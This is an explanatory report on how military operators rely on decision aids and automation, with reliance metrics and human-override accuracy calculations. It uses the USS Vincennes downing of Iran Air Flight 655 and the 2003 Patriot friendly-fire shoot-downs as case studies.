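# Decision aids and decision automation in defence: how people use machine advice and when their approval counts

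## Decision aids, decision automation and how reliance is measured

Armed forces use software that helps people make decisions and, in some systems, makes the decisions itself. A decision aid, also called a decision-support system, gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the choice to that person. For example, a program might mark a radar contact as probably hostile. Decision automation selects an option and carries it out, though some systems let a person object first. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles once the crew has switched it to automatic is one example.

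Militaries use decision aids for much more than weapons. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists uses from tracking friendly and enemy forces to allocating supplies and setting priorities for medical care. Ukraine's forces use the programs Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data and draw recommendations from it. The United States and other governments have policies meant to keep a person in charge when a recommendation concerns the use of force. Often this means that someone approves what the software proposes. That approval can be a considered judgement or a reflex, and the two look alike to an observer. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have developed terms and calculations that help to tell them apart.

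### Stages and levels of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the path from raw data to action into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage heavily, lightly or not at all.

Air defence, the work of detecting aircraft and missiles and shooting down the hostile ones, includes all four stages. At the gathering stage, a radar detects a contact, tracks it and sends a coded query that a friendly or civilian aircraft should answer. At the analysis stage, software combines speed, height, course and any reply into a probable identity and an estimate of danger. Armed forces call much of this work threat evaluation. *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling,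 2015), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, defines threat evaluation as determining whether something intends harm and ranking it by level of threat. The choosing stage includes weapons allocation, which means deciding which launcher to use against which contact, and when to fire. At the acting stage, the system launches an interceptor and steers it.

An error at one stage carries through to the later ones. If the analysis stage labels an airliner as a fighter, the passengers can be killed even if every later stage works perfectly. An officer who chooses the target but sees only the software's label for each contact therefore controls less of the decision than the organisation chart shows.

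The stages describe which part of the work a machine does. An older scale describes how much authority it has. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and their ten levels later spread to aviation and defence. In the condensed version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used, the levels run as follows:

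1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
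10. It chooses and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 2 to 5 are called decision aids here, and decision automation begins at level 6. The scale does not account for how much time operators have or what they know. Level 5 includes both an operator who has ten minutes and a second source of information and one who has four seconds and a green box on a screen.

### In, on and out of the loop

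Defence documents more often describe automation in terms of a loop, meaning the cycle of sensing, processing and acting that an automated system repeats. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each significant action, usually a decision to target or fire. With a human on the loop, the system needs no approval, but a person watches and can interrupt. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving its actions or watching to interrupt them. The operator is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Level 7 could be either on or out of the loop, depending on whether the person still has time to call the action back.

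In-the-loop and on-the-loop control differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy, confused or asleep, the missile still launches when they are on the loop, but not when they are in it.

These terms are not fully settled. Pilling's glossary defines both human "on-the-loop" and "supervised autonomy", which describe much the same arrangement, but the second places the supervising human outside the loop. The glossary is more useful where it splits autonomy by function. Firing autonomy is the ability to open fire without recourse to a human. Target selection autonomy is the freedom to pick targets by the system's own assessment of their military value. Full autonomy, in this scheme, requires both. A gun that fires by itself at whatever a person has designated has only firing autonomy. A program that picks targets for human crews to attack has something close to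 target selection autonomy alone. "Human in the loop" describes that program correctly but doesn't show how much of the choosing it has done.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A trusted autonomous system is one that people allow to act with some independence because there is evidence that it will stay within set limits. In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review of British and allied policy, Krause (2021) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which varies with the relationship between operator and machine, the type of decision that people hand over, and the maturity of the technology. The British research programme behind the review wanted systems "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice", two qualities that do not always occur together.

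Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and engineers can study it without an operator by measuring how often the system errs, under what conditions, and how badly. Trust is the operator's attitude towards the system, and it changes with experience, rumour and training. A new software version can make a system less trustworthy without changing how much operators trust it.

Krause describes two problems that arise when a system's independence does not match its ability. Giving wide freedom to a system that handles little well encourages over-trust, while tightly restricting a capable system prevents its operators from benefiting from what it can do.

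Reliance is what the operator does, which is distinct from trust. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) insist on this distinction in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* because many experiments do not separate the two. Trust can influence reliance but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also matter. An operator with eight seconds left may follow an aid he or she distrusts. A questionnaire on trust will therefore not show whether the operator would catch a mistake.

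People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or under-use "disuse". They use "abuse" for cases where managers or designers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people left doing the rest of it, and they argue that this can promote both misuse and disuse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), took misuse and disuse as the starting point for work at the US Army Research Laboratory. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

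Current writing on military AI uses two narrower terms, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice. In an omission error, the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it. A single mistake made by following an aid does not prove bias, because even an excellent aid is sometimes wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice that deserved to be followed, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than human judgment.

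Disuse often has a sensible cause. Parasuraman and Riley attribute it to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one contact in 1,000 is hostile, and an aid flags 99 per cent of hostile contacts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the aid flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About ten alarms in eleven are therefore false, even though the aid classifies 99 per cent of contacts correctly. A crew that learns to discount these alarms has good reason to, but will be slow to react to a real one.

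### Right and wrong advice, followed or rejected

To measure reliance, Schoeffer and colleagues sort every decision by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right decision | Good advice lost (under-reliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error (over-reliance) | Machine error caught |

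Omission errors fit the table only if testers count the absence of an alarm as advice that nothing is there. If they log only the alarms, they will miss these errors.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. No operator can do this every time, because nobody knows at the moment of decision whether the advice is right. Calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong, is a more attainable goal. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects that the usual definition of appropriate reliance combines two separate problems. An operator may be mistaken about how often the aid is right in general, or may know the aid's record and still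 misjudge, from what the screen shows, whether to follow it in a particular case. Briefing crews on test results may correct the first problem without helping with the second.

Experimenters also have to choose when to show the advice. In one design, the person answers first, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two separate scores that this design can produce. The first is the share of people who switch to the right answer when they started with a wrong one and the advice was right. The second is the share who keep their right answer when the advice was wrong. Trials in which the person's first answer matched the advice are excluded because they do not show whether the person relied on it.

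In the other design the advice appears together with the task, as it does on most operational screens. The experimenter can see whether the final answer matches the advice, but not whether the person would have reached it alone. The answer-first design does show this, but it may also change how people respond to the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first guess. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists a compulsory first answer among the measures that can reduce over-reliance, so the experiment may itself improve the behaviour it measures. Its results could then overstate how well people use a system in practice, if real users see the recommendation before they answer.

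### When the person improves on the machine

Let an aid be right with probability a. When it is right, the operator accepts its advice with probability A. When it is wrong, the operator reaches the right answer anyway with probability R. The team can be right in two ways. The aid is right and the operator accepts, with probability a × A, or the aid is wrong and the operator gets there regardless, with probability (1 − a) × R. Both cannot happen in the same case, so the probabilities add:

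**team accuracy = aA + (1 − a)R**

If there are only two possible answers, hostile or harmless, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. If the operator must pick one building out of twenty, they can reject the wrong building and still pick another wrong one, so R will be lower than the rate at which they reject bad advice.

If an aid is right nine times in ten and the operator accepts 95 per cent of its correct advice, then out of 1,000 recommendations 900 are right, and the operator accepts 855 of those and rejects 45. The other 100 are wrong. With R = 0.3, the operator corrects 30 of them, and the team's score is 0.885. The aid alone would have scored 0.9, so the human check has made the results worse. With R = 0.6, the operator corrects 60, and the team's score rises to 0.915. The break-even point is R = 0.45, where the operator corrects 45 wrong recommendations and rejects 45 right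 ones.

The person therefore helps only when (1 − a)R is larger than a(1 − A). In words, the operator must correct more of the machine's errors than he or she introduces by rejecting good advice. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the same condition for two-way decisions. As the aid improves it becomes brutal, because there are fewer errors left to catch and more correct advice to spoil. For an operator who puts half of the aid's errors right (R = 0.5), the limits are these:

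| Aid is right | Operator must reject fewer than |
|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 1 correct recommendation in 8 |
| 90% | 1 in 18 |
| 95% | 1 in 38 |
| 99% | 1 in 198 |

When the aid is 99 per cent accurate, the operator improves on it only by rejecting fewer than about one correct recommendation in 200. Even an operator who caught every error would do worse than the aid by rejecting more than about one correct recommendation in 99.

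Two experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyse show the trade-off between accepting correct advice and overriding wrong advice. In an experiment by Liu and others (2021), the aid was right 67.4 per cent of the time. Participants who saw fixed explanations accepted about 85 per cent of the correct advice and overrode only about 13 per cent of the wrong advice, as calculated from the published shares. Their final decisions were right 61.5 per cent of the time, about six points below the aid. In a 2024 experiment by Schoeffer and others, participants without explanations accepted only two thirds of the correct advice but overrode half of the wrong advice. Because the aid was right only 57.1 per cent of the time, they had many errors to correct, and their accuracy was about two points higher than the aid's. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and others, which *Human-AI Complementarity* cites,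 found that human-AI teams often perform worse than one of the partners could alone.

An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad never helps on average, however often they intervene. If the aid is right 70 per cent of the time and the operator accepts 70 per cent of its advice at random, the expected team score is 58 per cent. The same operator would still beat the aid by luck in about 18 per cent of ten-decision trials, so a small exercise in which the humans appeared to add value is weak evidence that they did.

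Team accuracy can also stay the same when people use the aid very differently. Schoeffer and colleagues construct a case in which the aid is right 70 per cent of the time and two groups using it both score 60 per cent. One group follows 30 per cent of the advice and catches every machine error, but rejects much of the good advice. The other follows 90 per cent of the advice and catches no errors. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure could approve either group for duty. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) makes the same point about experiments, where a rise in accuracy may mean that people are better at telling good advice from bad, or only that they follow the machine more often.

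A and R also change when engineers improve the aid. People tend to rely more on a machine that performs well, as Schoeffer and colleagues note from earlier studies. Suppose an upgrade raises the aid's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.95, and the operator in the example with R = 0.6 now accepts 98 per cent of correct advice but corrects only 20 per cent of the errors. Team accuracy rises from 0.915 to 0.941, but the operator, who used to improve on the aid's accuracy, now reduces it slightly. The aid's accuracy, a, can also fall without any change to the software, when an enemy changes tactics or the weather worsens, and by then the operator may have lost the habit of checking.

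### When one error costs more than another

The formula gives every mistake the same weight, so a strike on a family home lowers the score by one point, as does a missed ammunition truck. Few commanders would consider these mistakes equal, and they are not equal in law.

For recommendations to strike, if a wrongful strike is k times as bad as a missed target, the operator reduces total harm when k(1 − a)R is larger than a(1 − A). In the earlier example with a = 0.9, A = 0.95 and R = 0.3, the weaker operator stops 30 wrongful strikes out of 1,000 recommended strikes and lets 45 valid targets go. If both errors count equally, the operator increases total harm. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad, the operator reduces the harm from 1,000 units to 745. With the 99 per cent aid and R = 0.5, the same weighting raises the share of good advice the operator can reject without increasing total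 harm from one in 198 to about one in 20.

Under the same weights, an operator should strike only if the probability that the target is valid exceeds k/(k + 1), which is about 91 per cent at k = 10. An operator who knows only that the aid is right in nine recommendations out of ten should then refuse every one, because 90 per cent is below that threshold. To approve a strike, the operator needs further evidence about the particular target.

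The calculation reverses when the aid recommends holding fire, because an operator who overrides correct advice then commits a wrongful strike. With the 99 per cent aid, R = 0.5 and k = 10, the operator does more good than harm only by overriding fewer than about one in 2,000 correct "hold" recommendations. This is a reason to let one person's doubt stop a strike, but to require much more than one person's judgement before anyone attacks a target that the software has advised against. In air defence k can be lower, since a ship's crew that wrongly holds fire against a real missile may lose the ship.

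Schoeffer and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a weighted score that penalises following wrong advice more than rejecting right advice. The score suits the strike recommendations, but it does not distinguish between following a wrong "strike" and following a wrong "hold". A military test has to make that distinction, because only following a wrong "strike" leads to an attack on the wrong people.

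### Reasons for a human decision besides accuracy

Some people would want a human to decide even if the operator made no difference to the error rate or made it slightly worse. In Pilling's summary of the dispute over autonomous weapons, opponents claim that only humans can interpret a situation well enough to judge whether a particular person is a legitimate target, and that only a human has the right to decide to kill. Defenders reply that machines may in practice behave more humanely, because a machine can be put in harm's way and so has less need to shoot first, and because it does not rape, panic or take revenge.

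That reply directly addresses the claim about interpretation, since both are predictions about conduct and tests could in principle settle which is correct. It does not address the claim about rights, because someone who holds that a human must answer for each killing will not be persuaded by a further drop in a machine's error rate. Accountability raises a similar problem. Krause records the fear that handing decisions to machines will erode responsibility, and even if the error rate were low, it would remain unclear who is responsible for the errors that still occur. Diplomats and lawyers debate these questions in terms of meaningful human control, the disputed standard for how much understanding, time and power a person must have over a use of force.

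R also matters to anyone who wants a human decision for its own sake. An operator who approves everything has A = 1 and R = 0, so the team's accuracy is exactly the machine's, a, even though the operator has decided nothing. This will rarely be apparent in ordinary operation, because a good aid makes so few errors. At 99 per cent accuracy, 200 recommendations contain about two wrong ones, far too few to estimate R.

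Testers can get around the shortage with seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations deliberately included in a test to see whether the operator catches them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) requires any such test to score catching errors and leaving correct output alone together, since an operator who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. The proportion of seeded errors also matters. If a third of the recommendations in an exercise are wrong, the crew will soon notice and start checking everything, and their score will overstate how closely they would check on an ordinary night watch.

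## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Aegis recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along an ordinary airline route, while the crew believed an Iranian fighter was descending towards them.

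The main record of those minutes is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

### The seven minutes of the flight

Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake in May 1987, the rules were revised to make clear that American captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. The cruiser was exchanging fire with gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters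 there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

Aegis detected the airliner at 10:17 local time, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. Standing orders required crews to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator did so. At 10:20 the identification supervisor announced over an internal voice circuit that the contact had sent a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator then labelled the contact "F-14" on the large screens. The ship broadcast warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies but got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening because they were busy with the climb and air traffic control.

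At 10:21 the officer directing the air battle told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. Headquarters had no usable live data link and could not check what the contact was. Around the same time an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it. Rogers held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles. The tactical information coordinator, a console operator, then repeatedly reported that the contact was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, and the first missile hit 38 seconds later.

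| | Aegis recorded | The crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, as well as Mode III |
| Altitude as the ship fired | More than 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 to 450 knots |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing | Iranian F-14 |

The Pentagon's first public account also repeated the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially described the aircraft as diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor.

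The transponder error probably came from the way one console worked. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. When the identification supervisor selected a contact, his console picked up replies from the contact's position at that moment, and it stayed set to that position as the contact moved away. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the console was still picking up replies from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II code. Aegis's central computers, which matched each reply to a track, never linked Mode II to the airliner.

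### Correct data without an identification

The investigation of the shoot-down supports neither of two opposing accounts of how the crew used Aegis. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. According to an article from the Stanley Center, Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much.

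Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, height and speed and logged its transponder code, but it did not identify the type of aircraft. In his review of the findings, Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do this, and that it was still a matter for human judgment. Aegis could automatically label a track "assumed enemy", but only at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed. People supplied both of the airliner's labels, "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14".

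Even the correct data were not enough to identify the aircraft. Iranian military aircraft also replied in Mode III and sometimes followed airline routes. A steady climb was better evidence, and Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Someone had to combine the climb and the code with the airline timetable, and allow for a late departure, to conclude that this was Flight 655. The crew had the timetable, and the identification supervisor looked at it when the contact first appeared.

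Two men on the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, recalled identifying the contact as an Iranian airliner from its transponder code and altitude. They gave this evidence after the aircraft's identity was known, and the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing it. The *Sides*'s captain separately judged that the contact was no threat to his ship.

The best support for Kahn and colleagues is Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis's data alone. But Aegis gave no advice about what the aircraft was, so the crew had none to reject. The closest the crew came to over-reliance was trusting the Mode II reading, a real signal that the supervisor matched to the wrong aircraft.

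### Competing explanations

Fogarty could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the tapes, so he asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who already expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. The coordinator was sure that he was watching an F-14, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reasoned that the coordinator could not have been reading the altitude off his screen, which showed it rising. But the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and their diagnosis mostly labels the error without explaining it. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself.

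Some of the testimony may also describe the falling wreckage. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to the airliner's height about half a minute after the missile hit.

The displays made a false report hard to catch. Four large screens showed the commanders each contact's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small text display, remember it, and check it again later. Rogers left that display to operators he considered better trained to read it, and his own large screen showed the gunboats. After seeing a mock-up, Crowe recommended adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. *Machine Failing* (2024) places much of the responsibility for such risks on the procurement officials and contractors who make decisions about military software. The display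 helps explain why others missed the error, but it is a weaker explanation for how the error began, because the coordinator had the right number in front of him.

Rogers gave a different explanation in interviews, which *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) draws on. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131 over the shared data link, and Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting anyone. The number 4474 was then given to an American A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending more than 100 miles away. According to Rogers, he asked "What is 4474 doing?", an operator typed in the old number, and the console showed the A-6's figures.

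The tapes support part of this account. At 10:22 someone called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. That is very close to the speed crew members remembered and about 70 knots faster than the airliner. Fogarty had ruled out two aircraft carrying the same number at once, but Rogers was describing a number that passed from one aircraft to another. Dotterway concluded that the data supported Rogers and that stress mattered less than the investigators thought. Her statistics show that the second 4474 was a different aircraft, which was already clear from its distance, but they cannot show that it led to the reports of a descent. That aircraft was also at 11,900 feet, far above the 7,800 that several people remembered, and it had left the system before the coordinator's last reports. Confusion over track numbers could have started the reports of a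 descent, but it does not explain why they continued.

Staffing decisions also weakened the checks. For the Gulf, Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him and given him the radio link to headquarters as an extra duty. A less experienced officer took over the post that normally coordinates the ship's air defence. In the last minute or so, this officer pressed "engage" several times before selecting a weapon, although the system required a weapon to be selected first. The trusted officer's display showed the true altitude, but he passed on the coordinator's reports without looking at it. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with.

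### What the right altitude might have changed

The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He also thought the crew would have treated an "unidentified assumed hostile" contact the same way without the F-14 label. If Crowe is right, Rogers's decision depended mainly on the aircraft's course, the airfield it had left and its silence, and correcting the crew's two worst errors would not have saved the passengers. The approval from headquarters added little protection either, because headquarters relied on the ship's own reports.

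Aegis's sensors would have scored almost perfectly in a test on this flight, but Rogers based his decision on a spoken report from an officer who had heard it from an operator. Accurate data cannot improve a decision if they do not reach the person deciding, or if they take too long to read under pressure. A test of the machine alone will miss this kind of failure, so testers also have to record what people read off the screens and what they tell each other.

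### The Navy's decision aid

The shoot-down led the Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The programme produced a prototype decision aid for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who work together to decide whether to fire. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the aid's design and an early test.

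The programme first studied how officers make decisions. When they assessed a situation, about 87 per cent of their exchanges of information involved matching what they saw to something familiar. In about 12 per cent, they built a story to explain facts that did not fit. Experienced crews using existing displays in a simulator made errors much like those suspected on the *Vincennes*. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later. These findings make both Rogers's explanation and the psychological one more plausible, but cannot establish which applied in 1988.

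The designers rearranged data that the ship already had and left as many decisions as possible to the officers. An arrow next to each contact's altitude showed whether it was climbing, level or descending, so nobody had to remember the previous number. A side view plotted the contact's height against its distance from the ship, with its past path and the range of each side's weapons. These displays were meant to help officers recognise a situation quickly. For ambiguous contacts, another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer had to accept to believe it. For Flight 655, such a list could have shown the steady climb next to the F-14 label. Other displays ranked the most urgent contacts and showed which steps the ship's orders required at each distance.

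Eight expert teams tried the aid in a simulator. Each team ran four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with the aid added to its usual displays and two without. At set times the researchers asked which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, teams named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios, but not late, when the danger may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time passing sensor data by voice. The aid made no difference to how often they warned contacts or locked radar on to them.

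The aid helped officers notice real threats sooner, but these results do not show that it would have saved an airliner, because Morrison and colleagues do not report how many harmless aircraft the teams attacked with and without it. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such attacks, but this was their opinion after a simulation. The researchers could not separate the effects of individual displays, so there is no result for the altitude arrow alone. They also tested an earlier version of the aid, which lacked the built-in map of the version they describe. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, later set out plans to study the aid together with crew training.

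Unlike Aegis in 1988, the prototype also produced its own threat assessment, which the evidence panel explained. The officers who tested it asked for a way to overrule that assessment.

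## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, software in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system labelled targets wrongly, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had mislabelled Flight 655 themselves. Patriot screens showed enemy missiles where there were only friendly aircraft. Patriot missiles shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Between the two shoot-downs, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

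### How a Patriot battery works

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where an officer and an assistant sit at two screens. The radar finds and tracks objects. Software compares each object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria, then marks the object on the screens with a symbol, such as the one for a ballistic missile. These characteristics include whether the object has "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment that responds to the battery's coded query. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries and answers to an Air Force authority.

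The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, much of that time for the Army. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop". The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. In both modes, software does the classifying, and the crew adds whatever it knows from elsewhere, applies the rules of engagement, and approves or stops the shot.

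The contractor's engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and targets are harder to identify. In automatic mode, operators also had few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use this mode.

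The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's view of Patriot's automatic mode. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the mode. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on it, but he says the warning had no effect.

By 2003 Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In 30 days they engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,500 sorties, but those two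 made up about 18 per cent of the eleven targets they fired at.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as the self-defence rules allowed, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

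The RAF's Board of Inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely caused by a power failure (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know that their aircraft was not answering the battery's query. The battery was using Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF. It could not try Mode 1, an unencrypted code used by all coalition aircraft, because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power, a Mode 1 query might have gone unanswered too.

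The crew also lacked a view of the wider airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. Nearly everything they knew about the target came from their own radar and software. The missing IFF reply was weaker confirmation than it may have seemed, because the lack of a reply was already one of the criteria for the missile symbol.

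The inquiry found that the dead airmen had followed the published speed and height procedures, which planners had written without allowing for where the Patriots were. It also ruled out the navigator having switched off the IFF. Early reports had suggested that the airmen were at fault, and Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a claim that they had missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft. US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

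### The F-16

A day or two later, near Najaf in Iraq, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy missile site and fired an anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar but hurt nobody. This was the kind of attack that the Tornado's descent had resembled.

The pilot did not know whose radar it was. Neither the Defense Science Board nor *Machine Failing* records how the Patriot's software had classified the F-16, or how long the pilot had to decide. According to an article about the clash on the website Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign, Patriot radars locked on to aircrews so often that many feared the system more than Iraq's missiles. The Air Force insisted that the F-16 pilot had not known the radar was American. Another F-16 pilot remarked that there was now one fewer radar to target them.

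### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shoot-down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Early on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion command post accepted the identification. Seconds later Echo Battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile, apparently heading for its position. According to Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone more confident.

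The agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked. Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close together could create "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles when following the same aircraft. Suppose each radar shows a ghost on one friendly flight in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one on only one flight in a million. But if the radars cause the ghosts by interfering with each other, whenever one shows a ghost the other may too, and the second report adds almost nothing.

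An officer at the command post then ordered Echo Battery to bring its launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only for the battery to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that it was in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher became available. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who had travelled with the battalion, gives a similar account from unnamed sources. Pressing one button would have shown the crew whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the system fired two Patriots before anyone could check.

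There was no ballistic missile for the interceptors to hit. As one of them neared the predicted meeting point, it switched on its seeker, which found White's aircraft. White, the only person aboard, died.

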